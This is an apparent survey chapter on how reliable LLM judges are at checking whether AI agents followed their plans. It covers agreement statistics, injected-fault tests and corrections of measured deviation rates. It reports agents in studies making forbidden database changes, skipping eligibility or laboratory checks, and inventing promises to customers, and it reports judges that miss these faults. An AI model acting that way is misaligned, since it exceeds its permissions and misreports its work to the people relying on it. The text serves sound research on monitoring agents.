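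Using a different model from the same family may not make the judge independent either. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle both images and text, and found signs of favouritism in 9 of 12 pairings of one Qwen-based model with another.

### Why a panel adds less than its size suggests

An evaluator can dilute one judge's bias by averaging several judges, but the benefit depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If *n* judges have equally variable errors and the correlation between any two is *ρ*, their average is about as precise as the average of

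*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, three judges are worth 1.5 independent ones and nine are worth 1.8. No number of judges would be worth more than two. If they all share a bias, such as leniency towards fluent agents, averaging doesn't remove it at all.

Judges from different developers might err more independently, but the AJ-Bench results don't show whether they do, because the paper reports each judge's error rates separately. With access, GPT-5 mini passed 38% of the failed file runs and DeepSeek passed 49%. If their errors were independent, about 19% of these runs would get past both judges. If DeepSeek made every mistake that GPT-5 mini made, 38% would get past both, and adding DeepSeek would catch nothing that GPT-5 mini had missed. The true overlap could be anywhere from none to 38%.

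Judges that read the same trace are likely to make some of the same errors. For example, if the log omits the result of the eligibility check, none of them can read it. They usually also share a prompt and any ambiguity in it. Letting them discuss the case can add to the shared errors, since the survey by You and colleagues lists agreement on a wrong answer among the risks of deliberation.

To measure how much two judges' errors overlap, an evaluator needs traces with trusted labels and a count of those that both judges get wrong. If the overlap is large, giving one judge the evidence missing from the log may help more than adding another judge that reads the same log.

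## Agreement between repeated runs, judges and people

Trusted labels usually come from people, but people can disagree about whether an agent followed its plan. They would agree on some runs even if they were guessing, so researchers usually correct for chance when they measure agreement.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa makes this correction for two raters:

*κ* = (*p*ₐ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

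where *p*ₐ is the share of items on which the raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If one rater answers "yes" for a share *a* of the items and the other for a share *b*, then *p*ₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Oota and colleagues used kappa to test their structure verifier, which passes a run if the agent carried out every checkable step in the declared order. Two people independently judged whether each of 100 ALFWorld traces had preserved the plan. They agreed on 71 traces, and kappa was 0.35. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement:

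*p*ₑ = (0.71 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.55.

The two people would have agreed by chance in about 55 of 100 cases, which is the rate expected if each gave the more common verdict about two-thirds of the time. They agreed in 16 more cases than that, or roughly 35% of the 45 further agreements possible.

Kappa was 0.42 for traces from Gemma-4, 0.37 for DeepSeek-V4 and 0.19 for Qwen3.6, although only 18 traces came from Qwen3.6.

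Careful people could differ on the run with the two pillows. The plan was to put the first pillow on the sofa before fetching the second. The agent issued a command to take the second pillow while still holding the first, then took the second pillow again at the proper time. Someone could reasonably count the early command as a step out of order, or ignore it as a harmless extra.

### What an unstable human reference can support

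The verifier's kappa was 0.31 with one person and 0.34 with the other. Oota and colleagues take the closeness of these values to 0.35 as a sign that the verifier has no dominant systematic bias. But kappa doesn't show the direction of the errors, so it can't rule out such a bias.

The two people disagreed on 29 traces, and on each of these the verifier had to agree with one of them. If its chance agreement with each person was between 50 and 55%, the two kappas imply that it disagreed with both people on about 16 to 19 of the other 71 traces. It may have marked traces as failures when both people passed them, or passed traces that both people failed. A count of each kind of disagreement would be more useful to a developer than another kappa.

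A simple model of what a good verifier could achieve assumes that every trace has a right answer, and that the two people are equally accurate and make independent errors in both directions. For them to agree on 71% of traces, each must be right about 82% of the time, since 0.824² + 0.176² = 0.71. A perfect verifier would then have a kappa of about 0.6 with each of them. The actual verifier did about as well as a third person of the same ability would have.

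Errors of this size can distort a reported rate. If only 10% of runs kept to their plans, a check that was right 82% of the time, both on those runs and on the rest, would pass 24% of all runs. Comparing two agents is safer, provided that the check is wrong equally often on both.

The researchers chose the sample partly by the verifier's verdicts, so its mix of passes and failures may differ from the full set's, and kappa depends on that mix. All 100 traces in the sample came from ALFWorld, so this test doesn't cover the verifier's rules for programming and web tasks.

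### Labels for single actions

People agree far more closely about single actions. In a study by Liu and colleagues, two of the researchers assigned 320 SWE-agent actions to plan phases without seeing their program's labels. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among more than two raters, was 0.99 across the program's labels and the two researchers' labels. If the four phases were equally common, the three sets of labels would have differed on only two to five actions.

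The sampling made this an easy test. For each of four models, the researchers drew 20 runs and took the first action in each phase. Since the 80 runs yielded 320 actions, every sampled run must have contained all four phases, so the result provides little evidence about whether the program misses phases. If it failed to recognise an unusual reproduction test and recorded the phase as skipped, that run would probably not have been sampled. The sample also excluded out-of-plan actions, such as running a project's existing tests, although the fidelity score depends on them.

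A verdict on a whole run combines many decisions about individual steps, so even rare disagreements can add up on a long plan. Two people could also reach the same overall verdict for different reasons.

In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtained reliable step labels on much longer tasks, at considerable expense. They collected over 67,000 labels on runs of 305 desktop tasks, each with an average of nine subgoals that the agent must complete in order. A language model wrote the subgoals and people corrected them, so the subgoals form a reference plan rather than one the agent declared.

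For each step of a run, a trained annotator recorded which subgoal the step targeted, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. A reviewer labelled the same run independently before giving feedback. Annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task.

The table compares the people with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best LLM judge in the study, at its highest reasoning setting. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each possible answer, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one.

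| Question about each step | Kappa between people | Macro-F1, people | Macro-F1, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge was close to human performance on targets and completion but far behind on feasibility and progress. It judged the subgoal infeasible 5.1% of the time, compared with 15.3% for people. Reasoning made this worse. Without it, the same model gave that answer 9.7% of the time and had a higher feasibility score, 67.5.

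A judge that is wrong about whether a step was feasible can wrongly attribute its absence to the agent. For example, if the shop's eligibility tool was offline, the refund agent couldn't have run the check, but a judge that marked the check as feasible would record an omission.

The completion score of 94.3 probably overstates how well the judge performs. Wang and colleagues scored each answer only if the judge had answered the preceding questions about that step correctly, which excluded many of the steps it had already misjudged. All the judges came from the GPT-5.6 family because other models couldn't accept hundreds of screenshots in one request.

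A model that did well on one question could do poorly on another. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, scored 97.7 on targets but only 52.8 on progress, where flipping a coin would score at most about 50.

### Repeated runs of one judge

An LLM judge can also disagree with itself when it scores the same trace twice. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of raters, and it can handle numerical scores as well as yes-or-no labels:

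*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ.

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between scores for the same trace, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between scores picked from the whole set. For numerical scores, disagreement is usually the squared difference between two scores.

Suppose a judge scores two refund runs five times each, on a scale from 0 to 3. The faithful run gets 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 and the careless one gets 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. Then *D*ₒ is 0.4, *D*ₑ is about 4.1 and alpha is 0.90. If both runs had been faithful and each had got 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, *D*ₒ would still be 0.4, but *D*ₑ would fall to 0.36 and alpha to −0.13. The judge is equally consistent in both cases, but alpha is lower in the second because the traces are too similar for the judge to tell apart.

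Jia and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 five times with the same prompt on each of 59 traces from the research system. Alpha was 0.827 for plan adherence and 0.628 for plan quality. With scores rescaled from 0 to 1, the standard deviation across the five runs averaged 0.082 for adherence and 0.171 for quality. On the programming traces, the judge that rated efficiency had a low average standard deviation, 0.041, but its alpha was also low, at 0.618, possibly because the traces were similar in efficiency.

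To make the plan quality judge more consistent, the researchers used OpenEvolve, a tool in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to improve a chosen measure. They chose to minimise the standard deviation of the judge's scores. Alpha for plan quality rose to 0.814, and the average standard deviation fell to 0.078. The prompts they optimised often ended up with more detailed rubrics and more explicit criteria.

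The rise in alpha suggests that the new rubric still distinguishes between plans. A low standard deviation alone would not show this, because a judge told to give every plan a 2 would have a standard deviation of zero but would not produce a high alpha. Neither measure shows that the rubric distinguishes between plans correctly, since a rubric that only counted a plan's steps would also give very repeatable scores.

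Jia and colleagues treat each run as an independent rater, but five runs of one model show how much its judgments vary, not whether different judges agree. If Claude marks a step as done because the agent mentioned it, it will probably do so in most of the five runs, though other models or people might not.

### Comparison with human scores

The same study also compared its judges with people. The adherence judge's score matched the human score on 51 of the 59 test traces (86.4%), and the correlation between the scores was 0.917. With so few traces, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 93%.

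The 86.4% figure is for a three-level scale. The judge scored from 0 to 3, and the researchers merged 1 and 2 after noticing that the near misses came from these loosely defined middle scores.

Jia and colleagues say in the main text that one person scored each trace and another verified the scores, but in an appendix they say that three people reviewed and graded the traces. Three independent scores would be better evidence, because someone who verifies an existing score may accept one that they would not have given. In the appendix, they also report agreement between people of 0.67 on the test set, apparently across all six qualities that the judges rated, but they do not explain how they calculated it.

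The appendix also reports a kappa of 0.768 between the adherence judge and people. This is much higher than the 0.35 between the two people in the ALFWorld test, but the figures may not be comparable. The appendix gives a kappa of 0.763 for efficiency, although the judge matched the human score on only 35.6% of traces. Ordinary kappa cannot exceed raw agreement, so the reported kappas must use a different scale, different human scores, or a weighting that counts near misses as partial agreement.

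The efficiency judge was the most consistent of the six but matched people least often:

| Quality judged | Alpha over five runs | Match with human score | Correlation with human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution efficiency | 0.934 | 35.6% | 0.623 |
| Tool selection | 0.907 | 86.8% | 0.895 |
| Tool calling | 0.878 | 72.5% | 0.706 |
| Plan adherence | 0.827 | 86.4% | 0.917 |
| Logical consistency | 0.732 | 88.1% | 0.764 |
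| Plan quality | 0.628 | 69.5% | 0.672 |

Jia and colleagues suspect that the efficiency judge also marks agents down for errors that have little to do with efficiency, which would make its scores consistently too low.

Running a judge more times can't correct a consistent error, just as averaging a panel's scores can't remove a bias that all its judges share. If a judge always scored agent runs exactly one point too low, its alpha across repeated judgments and its correlation with the correct scores would both be 1.

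### A consistent judge that passes almost everything

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, found a consistent error of this kind in a simulated customer-service setting. The study used the airline and retail tasks of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and can change a company's database. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini acted as agents in 2,160 runs, and Im scored every run in four ways:

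- Native scoring compares the final database and the required actions with the benchmark's answer key.
- An LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the transcript, including the tool calls.
- A second version of that judge also receives the company's policy.
- A rule check compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one.

The judge without the policy gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of runs but agreed with native scoring on 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that native scoring failed, and failed 17 of the 1,153 that native scoring passed. These counts give a kappa of about 0.07. A judge that passed every run would have agreed with itself every time and with native scoring 53.4% of the time.

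Native scoring can also be wrong, so Im and a colleague from the same company independently labelled 120 runs without seeing the automatic verdicts. Their kappas were 0.69 for whether the agent had handled the task correctly, 0.32 for whether it had complied with the policy, and 0.48 for whether it had made the right decision about changing the database.

Because agreement on policy was low, the two people labelling met to clarify the criterion and labelled that question again. Raw agreement rose from 65% to 74%, but kappa fell from 0.317 to 0.306. Both people now answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to 63%. When one answer dominates, kappa can be low even though raw agreement is high, which statisticians call the prevalence paradox.

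Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa, has the same form but sets chance agreement at 2*π*(1 − *π*), where *π* is the average share of "yes" answers. AC1 rose from 0.315 to 0.595 in the second round. For the ALFWorld traces, it would be at least 0.48, compared with a kappa of 0.35. A study should therefore report raw agreement and how often each rater said "yes", so that readers can calculate either statistic.

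The next table gives each method's agreement with the final human labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 runs. The last row is for a rule that always answers "yes".

| Method | Task handled correctly | Complied with policy | Right decision on database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| Judge with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Rule check | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
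| Always "yes" | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

The judge without the policy did barely better on task handling than always answering "yes". It wrongly passed 39.9% of runs and wrongly failed 1.8%. On policy compliance, none of the four methods beat always answering "yes".

The two people settled their remaining disagreements, on 80 of the 360 labels, by discussion. When Im repeated the comparison using only the labels the two had agreed on independently, the main results for task handling and database decisions held. Oota and colleagues could test their verifier in the same way on the 71 traces where their annotators agreed. But those traces are probably easier, so the verifier's accuracy on them might overstate its general accuracy.

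### Forbidden changes and stricter judges

In 11 of the labelled runs, the agent made a change to the database that it should have refused. In one run, it cancelled a reservation that the policy didn't allow it to cancel. When the judge read shortened transcripts, it passed all 11 runs, whether or not it was given the policy. When it read the full text, it still passed 10 without the policy and all 11 with it.

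The rule check caught all 11 cases, but it could not have missed them, because Im selected them partly for containing an unexpected change to the database, which is what the rule detects. Im presents the result as a success for a simple method. A fairer test is the 53 runs in which people faulted the decision about the database, and the rule caught 24 of those. Most of the runs it missed involved a change that the task did call for, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The rule check also needs someone to specify in advance whether each request should lead to a change.

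These runs test compliance with a policy rather than a plan, but the judge could make the same mistake with the refund agent. If the agent skips the eligibility check and then politely confirms the refund, the conversation looks like good service.

A stronger judge made fewer errors of this kind. GPT-5.6 Sol, with the full transcript but no policy, passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. On task handling, it wrongly passed about 13% of runs and wrongly failed about 13%. When Im added the policy to the prompt, the judge passed none of the forbidden changes, but it also failed 40 of the 55 runs that people considered correct on all three questions, compared with 11 of the 55 without the policy. If a developer made the same change to the judge's prompt between two releases, the pass rate could fall sharply even if the agent had not changed.

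## Testing whether a judge detects real deviations

Human labels are unreliable when people disagree about whether a run followed its plan. Researchers can get more reliable labels by creating the deviation themselves. They take a correct run, change one step, and compare the judge's verdicts on the two versions.

### Changing one step

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) applied this method to a simulated refund desk much like the one in the running example. The instructed plan is a written procedure, which the language-model judges also receive. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item, check eligibility, refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate the case, and reply. The agent is a script that always follows this procedure, so its runs are correct by construction.

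To create a faulty run, a program does the following:

1. It takes the list of tool calls from a correct run.
2. It makes one change at one step, such as deleting the eligibility check.
3. It replays the altered list in a fresh copy of the simulated shop.

Replaying keeps the trace realistic. If the altered run looks up the policy for a nonexistent product, the tool returns an error, which appears in the trace. The payment tool will refund an order even if nobody has checked its eligibility, as a real one might. Software engineers have used a similar method, called mutation testing, since the 1970s. They deliberately introduce bugs into a program to check whether their tests catch them.

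The test set has 400 traces: 100 correct runs and 50 examples of each of six faults.

| Fault | Change to the run | Does the reply change? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No |
| Invented argument | Asks for the policy on a made-up product | No |
| Skipped check | Refunds without checking eligibility | No |
| Wrong amount | Refunds the full price despite a restocking fee | No |
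| Early stop | Stops before refunding, escalating or resolving the request | Yes |
| Invented promise | Adds a false statement to the reply | Yes |

The wrong tool is a substitution, the skipped check is an omission, and the early stop is an unfinished execution. The invented argument and the wrong amount are mistakes within a planned step. None of the faults swaps two steps, so the test can't show whether a judge detects reordering.

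### Why recall is not enough

One judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. In four of the six fault types, the reply was identical to the one in the correct run, so this judge could not detect the fault. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the faults of each type, but it flagged the correct runs just as often.

Paired discrimination removes this false credit. It is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their correct originals that it flags:

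Δ = (*b* − *c*) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of pairs, *b* is the number in which the judge flags only the faulty run, and *c* is the number in which it flags only the original. If a judge flags 45 of 100 faulty runs and 40 of the originals, its recall is 45% but Δ is only 0.05. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts don't depend on the fault scores about 0. The reply-only judge scored exactly 0 on all four types that leave the reply unchanged.

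| Judge | Recall | False alarms | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed rules | 67% | 0% | +0.60 |
| Reply only, 14B model | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
| Every step, 14B model | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
| Every step, majority of three 14B verdicts | 84% | 1% | +0.81 |
| Every step, 8B model | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

The 14B model is Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, and the 8B model is Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Both date from 2024 and are small enough to run on a workstation.

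The reply-only judge's recall minus its false-alarm rate is 0.28, but its paired score is only 0.16. This judge flagged 23 of the 34 correct runs that ended in a refund, but only 10 of the other 66. Two of the fault types occur only in cases where a refund was due, so the faulty runs contained more of the cases that this judge tended to flag even without a fault. Pairing removes that advantage by comparing each faulty run with its own original. The paired scores cover the 251 faults whose originals were among the 100 correct runs.

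A judge's recall can also change without any change in its ability to detect faults. Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge in October with the same model and prompt but a newer version of the software that runs the model. Its recall on the four undetectable fault types fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, while its discrimination stayed at zero.

The 8B judge is a more extreme case. It flagged 397 of the 400 traces, so its recall was almost perfect but its verdict carried no information. Its F1 score was still 0.85, because three-quarters of the test set was faulty. The judge named the altered step in 222 of the 297 faulty traces it flagged, so its output depended on the trace even though its verdict hardly did. The test used only one model and one prompt, so it can't show whether a better prompt would have fixed the problem.

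### What the step judge missed

The 14B judge that checked every step caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, and 48 of the 50 early stops. But it flagged only 9 of the 50 invented promises.

Each invented promise was one of four fixed sentences. The judge flagged the sentence about a voucher all 8 times, but flagged the other three only once in 42 cases. In one run, the agent followed the procedure and then told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appeared in any tool result. The judge went through the six steps, found them correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

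A keyword search found that 39 of the judge's 41 written explanations for these misses discussed the reply, and 11 mentioned the invented content but accepted it. A developer may need a separate check that compares each claim in the reply with the tool results, though Mohammadi did not test one.

Taking the majority of three verdicts did not help. The majority judge missed 42 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases all three verdicts missed the promise. Voting also took about three times as long as a single verdict.

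The judge was also better at detecting faults than at classifying them, and gave the wrong type for 74 of the 257 it caught. For example, it labeled most of the invented arguments as wrong-tool faults, which is a defensible label for a request for the policy on a product that doesn't exist. A developer who counts deviations by type would need to test the labels separately from detection.

### The view and the instruction

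The step judge had more evidence than the reply-only judge and a different task. To separate the two effects, Mohammadi published predictions and then tested all four combinations of evidence and task with the 14B model. This time the test included the original run for every fault, and there were 141 correct runs.

| Judge sees | Judge's task | False alarms | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, reply changed | Δ, all faults |
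|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Assess the reply | 23% | 0.00 | +0.46 | +0.15 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.49 | +0.16 |
| Every step | Assess the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.60 | +0.66 |
| Every step | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.53 | +0.84 |

Telling the model to check each step didn't help unless it could also see the steps. When it could, the instruction raised discrimination from 0.69 to 1.00 on faults that left the reply unchanged. Even when told to judge only the reply, the model flagged every refund with a skipped check or a wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented arguments and 6 of the 50 wrong tools, which had no effect on the payment.

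The prompt for an adherence judge should therefore require a verdict on each planned step. A judge that receives the full trace but rates whether the customer was well served may miss deviations that did no visible harm.

### From scripted runs to real agents

A script produced all these runs, and each faulty one contains a single artificial error. Real agents make different errors, often several at once. The injected faults can also leave clues that a real agent wouldn't. In 75 of the faulty runs, the agent refunds the full price but states the smaller authorised amount in its reply, so a judge that reads the steps has a second sign of the error.

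Mohammadi had the 14B model handle 60 refund requests itself. Automatic checks found faults in 13 runs, all early stops. The step judge flagged only 6 of these, although it had caught 44 of 50 injected early stops in the same set of reruns. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that read like a resolution. None of the injected faults followed this pattern.

The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that had passed the automatic checks. The step judge flagged 4 of those 47. Thirteen faulty runs are too few to rank the two judges. The same model also ran the agent and judged it, and the automatic checks can't detect when the agent uses the wrong tool or invents a promise.

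A rule requiring the script's exact sequence of calls had a similar problem. Because the rule copied the script, it caught all 50 wrong-tool faults and flagged no correct scripted run. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 agent runs that the other checks had passed. Most of those 27 had escalated the case more than once.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) used the paired method on more varied runs. The study made 416 faulty copies of 193 correct runs by agents that handle medical records, and 137 of the correct runs came from real agents. Six openly available models, including medical and general-purpose ones, judged them. The table gives the results for judges instructed to check each step.

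| Judge sees the task and | False alarms | Δ, answer unchanged | Δ, answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final answer | 54% | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Also the tool calls | 39% | +0.46 | +0.16 |
| Also the results | 7% | +0.81 | +0.68 |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 6% | +0.81 | +0.59 |

Tool results helped judges far more than the agent's reasoning did. The reasoning made judges worse at detecting misreported values, such as laboratory results, possibly because a confident explanation makes a wrong number look right. The benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check.

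Ghafouri also created 60 harmless edits, such as reordering the fields of a request, as a control, because a judge in the paired method might react to any unusual edit rather than to the error. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) extends the paired measure to 637 pairs and 13 families of faults, including fabricated claims and mismatches between the trace and the final state.

### Picking the better of two traces

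*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes a different use for altered traces, in which a judge compares the original with its altered copy and picks the better one. The nine alterations are corrupting an argument, removing a required argument, adding a meaningless one, swapping a tool's name, inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist, dropping an intermediate step, changing a tool's result, cutting the trace off halfway, and padding it with repeated steps.

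The judge sees every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. This makes it possible to measure three biases:

- Position bias is the difference in how often the original wins when it comes first and when it comes second.
- Length bias is how often the judge prefers a padded trace to the shorter original.
- Order inconsistency is how often the judge changes its verdict when the traces swap places.

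A judge can have little position bias and still be inconsistent, if the verdicts it changes when the order is swapped favour each position about equally often. In KC's tests on ordinary text, a compressed 7B version of Qwen2.5 picked the better English text 81.5% of the time and had a position bias of only 0.07, but it gave the same verdict in both orders for just 63% of the pairs. It preferred padded text in 7.5% of cases in English and 25% in Hindi. These figures come from ten original texts per language, and KC reports no results for agent traces.

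The design is also not well suited to measuring plan adherence, because the judge can compare both versions side by side, while a developer checking whether an agent deviated usually has only one trace. Some of the alterations may not make a run worse, since dropping an intermediate reasoning step could leave a shorter run that is just as good.

### When deviations are rare

Three-quarters of the *trajectory-judge* runs were faulty, far more than most developers would expect in practice. A larger share of a judge's flags are false alarms when deviations are rarer.

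If 50 of 1,000 runs contained a deviation, the reply-only judge would flag about 31 of them and 314 of the 950 correct runs, based on its error rates in Mohammadi's test. Only 9% of its flags would be right. The step judge would flag 43 of the 50. It had no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, it would also flag 34 correct runs, and just over half of its flags would be right. A test needs many more than 100 correct runs to show that a judge is precise enough when deviations are rare.

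### Correcting the measured rate

False alarms and misses also distort the overall deviation rate, but an evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. Specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate. If *θ* is the true deviation rate, *r* is recall and *s* is specificity, the judge flags a share

*p* = *θr* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *s*).

The first term is the real deviations that it catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for *θ* gives

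*θ* = (*p* + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for LLM judges.

The adherence judge built by Jia and colleagues provides figures for an example. In their test set of 281 errors that people had annotated, 65 were errors of plan adherence. The judge had a recall of 0.892 and a precision of 0.523, which implies that it caught 58 of the 65 and wrongly flagged 53 of the other 216. Its specificity was therefore 163/216, or about 0.755. If it flagged 30% of a new set of items, the estimate would be

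(0.30 + 0.755 − 1) / (0.892 + 0.755 − 1) = 0.055 / 0.647 ≈ 8.5%.

More than two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms. If the judge flagged fewer than 24.5% of the items, the estimate would be negative, because the judge should falsely flag 24.5% of items even in a set with no deviations. A negative estimate means that chance affected the result or that the error rates don't apply to the new items.

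The estimate is also sensitive to error in the specificity, which was measured on only 216 items and could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 81%. Over that range, the estimate goes from slightly below zero to about 16%, without counting any uncertainty about recall or the flagged share.

This calculation is an illustration, and its error rates should not be applied to whole runs because the items were annotated errors. The specificity therefore measures how often the judge did not flag other kinds of error, not how often it passed a faultless run. Jia and colleagues found that the human annotations were incomplete, so they think the judge's precision is higher than the published figure.

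The denominator, *r* + *s* − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It equals recall minus the false-alarm rate, the same difference that paired discrimination measures on matched runs. When *J* is 0.647, each percentage point of error in the flagged share becomes about 1.5 points in the estimate. When *J* is close to zero, as for the 8B judge, dividing by it gives a meaningless result.

### Error rates that differ between agents

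The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new runs as on the labelled ones. If they were also the same for every agent, a judge with a positive *J* would rank agents correctly on average even without the correction, because *p* increases with *θ*. In practice, a judge's error rates can differ enough between agents to change their ranking.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 judges with human labels on 931 smartphone runs. Each judge combined one of six methods with one of five language models. The labels record whether the agent completed its task, not whether it followed its plan. The judges were right on 76% to 91% of runs, and their errors moved agents by up to 13 places in a ranking of 24. Each "agent" in the ranking was one model on one of six benchmarks, so its position reflects task difficulty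 as well as the model's skill.

Two judges with almost the same accuracy can differ in how well they rank agents, because the pattern of their errors matters too. One judge used Qwen2.5-VL with a method from the SPA-Bench benchmark and was right 80% of the time. It was so lenient that the success rates it gave agents were off by 17 percentage points on average, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the human one. The other used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the AndroidArena method and was right 79% of the time. Its success rates were slightly closer to the human ones, but its ranking correlation was only 0.69, probably because its errors varied more from agent to agent.

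Across the 30 judges, F1 was the best predictor of a faithful ranking, while precision did not predict it. A judge can get high precision by accepting only the most obvious successes. One judge with 92% precision recognised 64% of the successful runs.

Correcting the scores can make a comparison worse if the evaluator uses one set of error rates for every agent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on exam questions. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. In the study's worst case, after correction with shared error rates, the less accurate of two models came out ahead with high confidence.

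A judge's error rate may differ between agents because agents produce different kinds of trace. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of three judges of web agents. The judges recognised 84 to 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third of traces, but only 18 to 48% in the longest group.

They also derive the size of the resulting bias. If the evaluator uses *r* and *s* but the judge's true rates for the new agent are *r*′ and *s*′, the corrected estimate is wrong by

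[*θ*(*r*′ − *r*) + (1 − *θ*)(*s* − *s*′)] / (*r* + *s* − 1).

Suppose the adherence judge's recall fell from 0.892 to 0.60 on an agent with longer traces, while its specificity stayed the same. If that agent's true deviation rate were 30%, the corrected estimate would be about 16%. A second agent with shorter traces and a true rate of 20% would then look worse, even though it deviated less.

In a partly simulated test with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that correcting with the same recall and specificity for every agent gave errors of up to 0.245. This correction never recovered the full ranking of the agents in 250 repetitions, even with the exact rates for the runs used to calibrate the judge. An evaluator therefore has to re-estimate the judge's error rates for each new agent, and probably after any change that makes the agent's traces much longer or different in kind.

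### Confidence intervals from a small labelled sample

A new agent needs new human labels, and the evaluator can also use them to calculate how uncertain the deviation rate is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the Rogan–Gladen estimate and a way to choose which items people should label to shorten the interval. Fiedler uses the bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate many times from random resamples of both the labelled and the judged items. The interval comes from the spread of the results.

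Prediction-powered inference avoids dividing by *J*. People label a small random sample of the agent's runs, and the judge scores that sample and a much larger one. In a version called PPI++, the estimate is

*θ* = *h* + *λ*(*p* − *q*),

where *h* is the deviation rate that people find in the small sample, *q* is the share the judge flags in that sample, and *p* is the share it flags in the large sample. The weight *λ* determines how much the judge's verdicts count. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* found that PPI++ is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction for yes-or-no verdicts.

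Suppose people label 100 refund runs and find 12 deviations. The judge flags 10 of those 12 and also 21 of the other 88 runs, so *q* is 0.31. It then flags 300 of another 1,000 runs. With *λ* = 1, the estimate is 0.12 + 0.30 − 0.31 = 0.11, or 11%, with a 95% interval of plus or minus about 9 percentage points. The human labels alone would give 12%, plus or minus about 6.4 points, so this judge's verdicts make the estimate less precise.

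*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that each extra judged item reduces the variance without adding bias, but the judge's errors on the small sample still contribute to the uncertainty. PPI++ chooses *λ* to limit this effect. In the refund example, the best value is about 0.27, which narrows the interval to 5.8 points either side. The judge's 1,000 extra verdicts narrow the interval about as much as 19 more human labels would. A judge with fewer false alarms would narrow it further. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to calculate in advance how many human labels a study needs for a given precision.

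Ameur and colleagues recommend a more flexible method, in which the evaluator gives each run a known probability of human review. The estimate is

*θ* = (1/*n*) Σ [*m*ᵢ + (*R*ᵢ / *φ*ᵢ)(*Y*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)],

where *m*ᵢ is the predicted probability that run *i* contains a deviation, based on the judge's verdict and features such as the trace's length. *φ*ᵢ is the run's probability of review, *R*ᵢ is 1 if a person reviews it and 0 otherwise, and *Y*ᵢ is the human label. Dividing by *φ*ᵢ makes each reviewed run stand in for similar runs that nobody reviewed. As long as the evaluator chooses runs at random with the stated probabilities, the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. The evaluator can also review more of the runs whose predictions are uncertain.

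In simulations, this method needed far fewer labels than estimating separate error rates for every kind of trace. With 48 kinds of trace, an evaluator using separate rates still had an average error of 0.077 with 4,800 labels. Randomly reviewing 12% of the new runs reduced the error to about 0.02.

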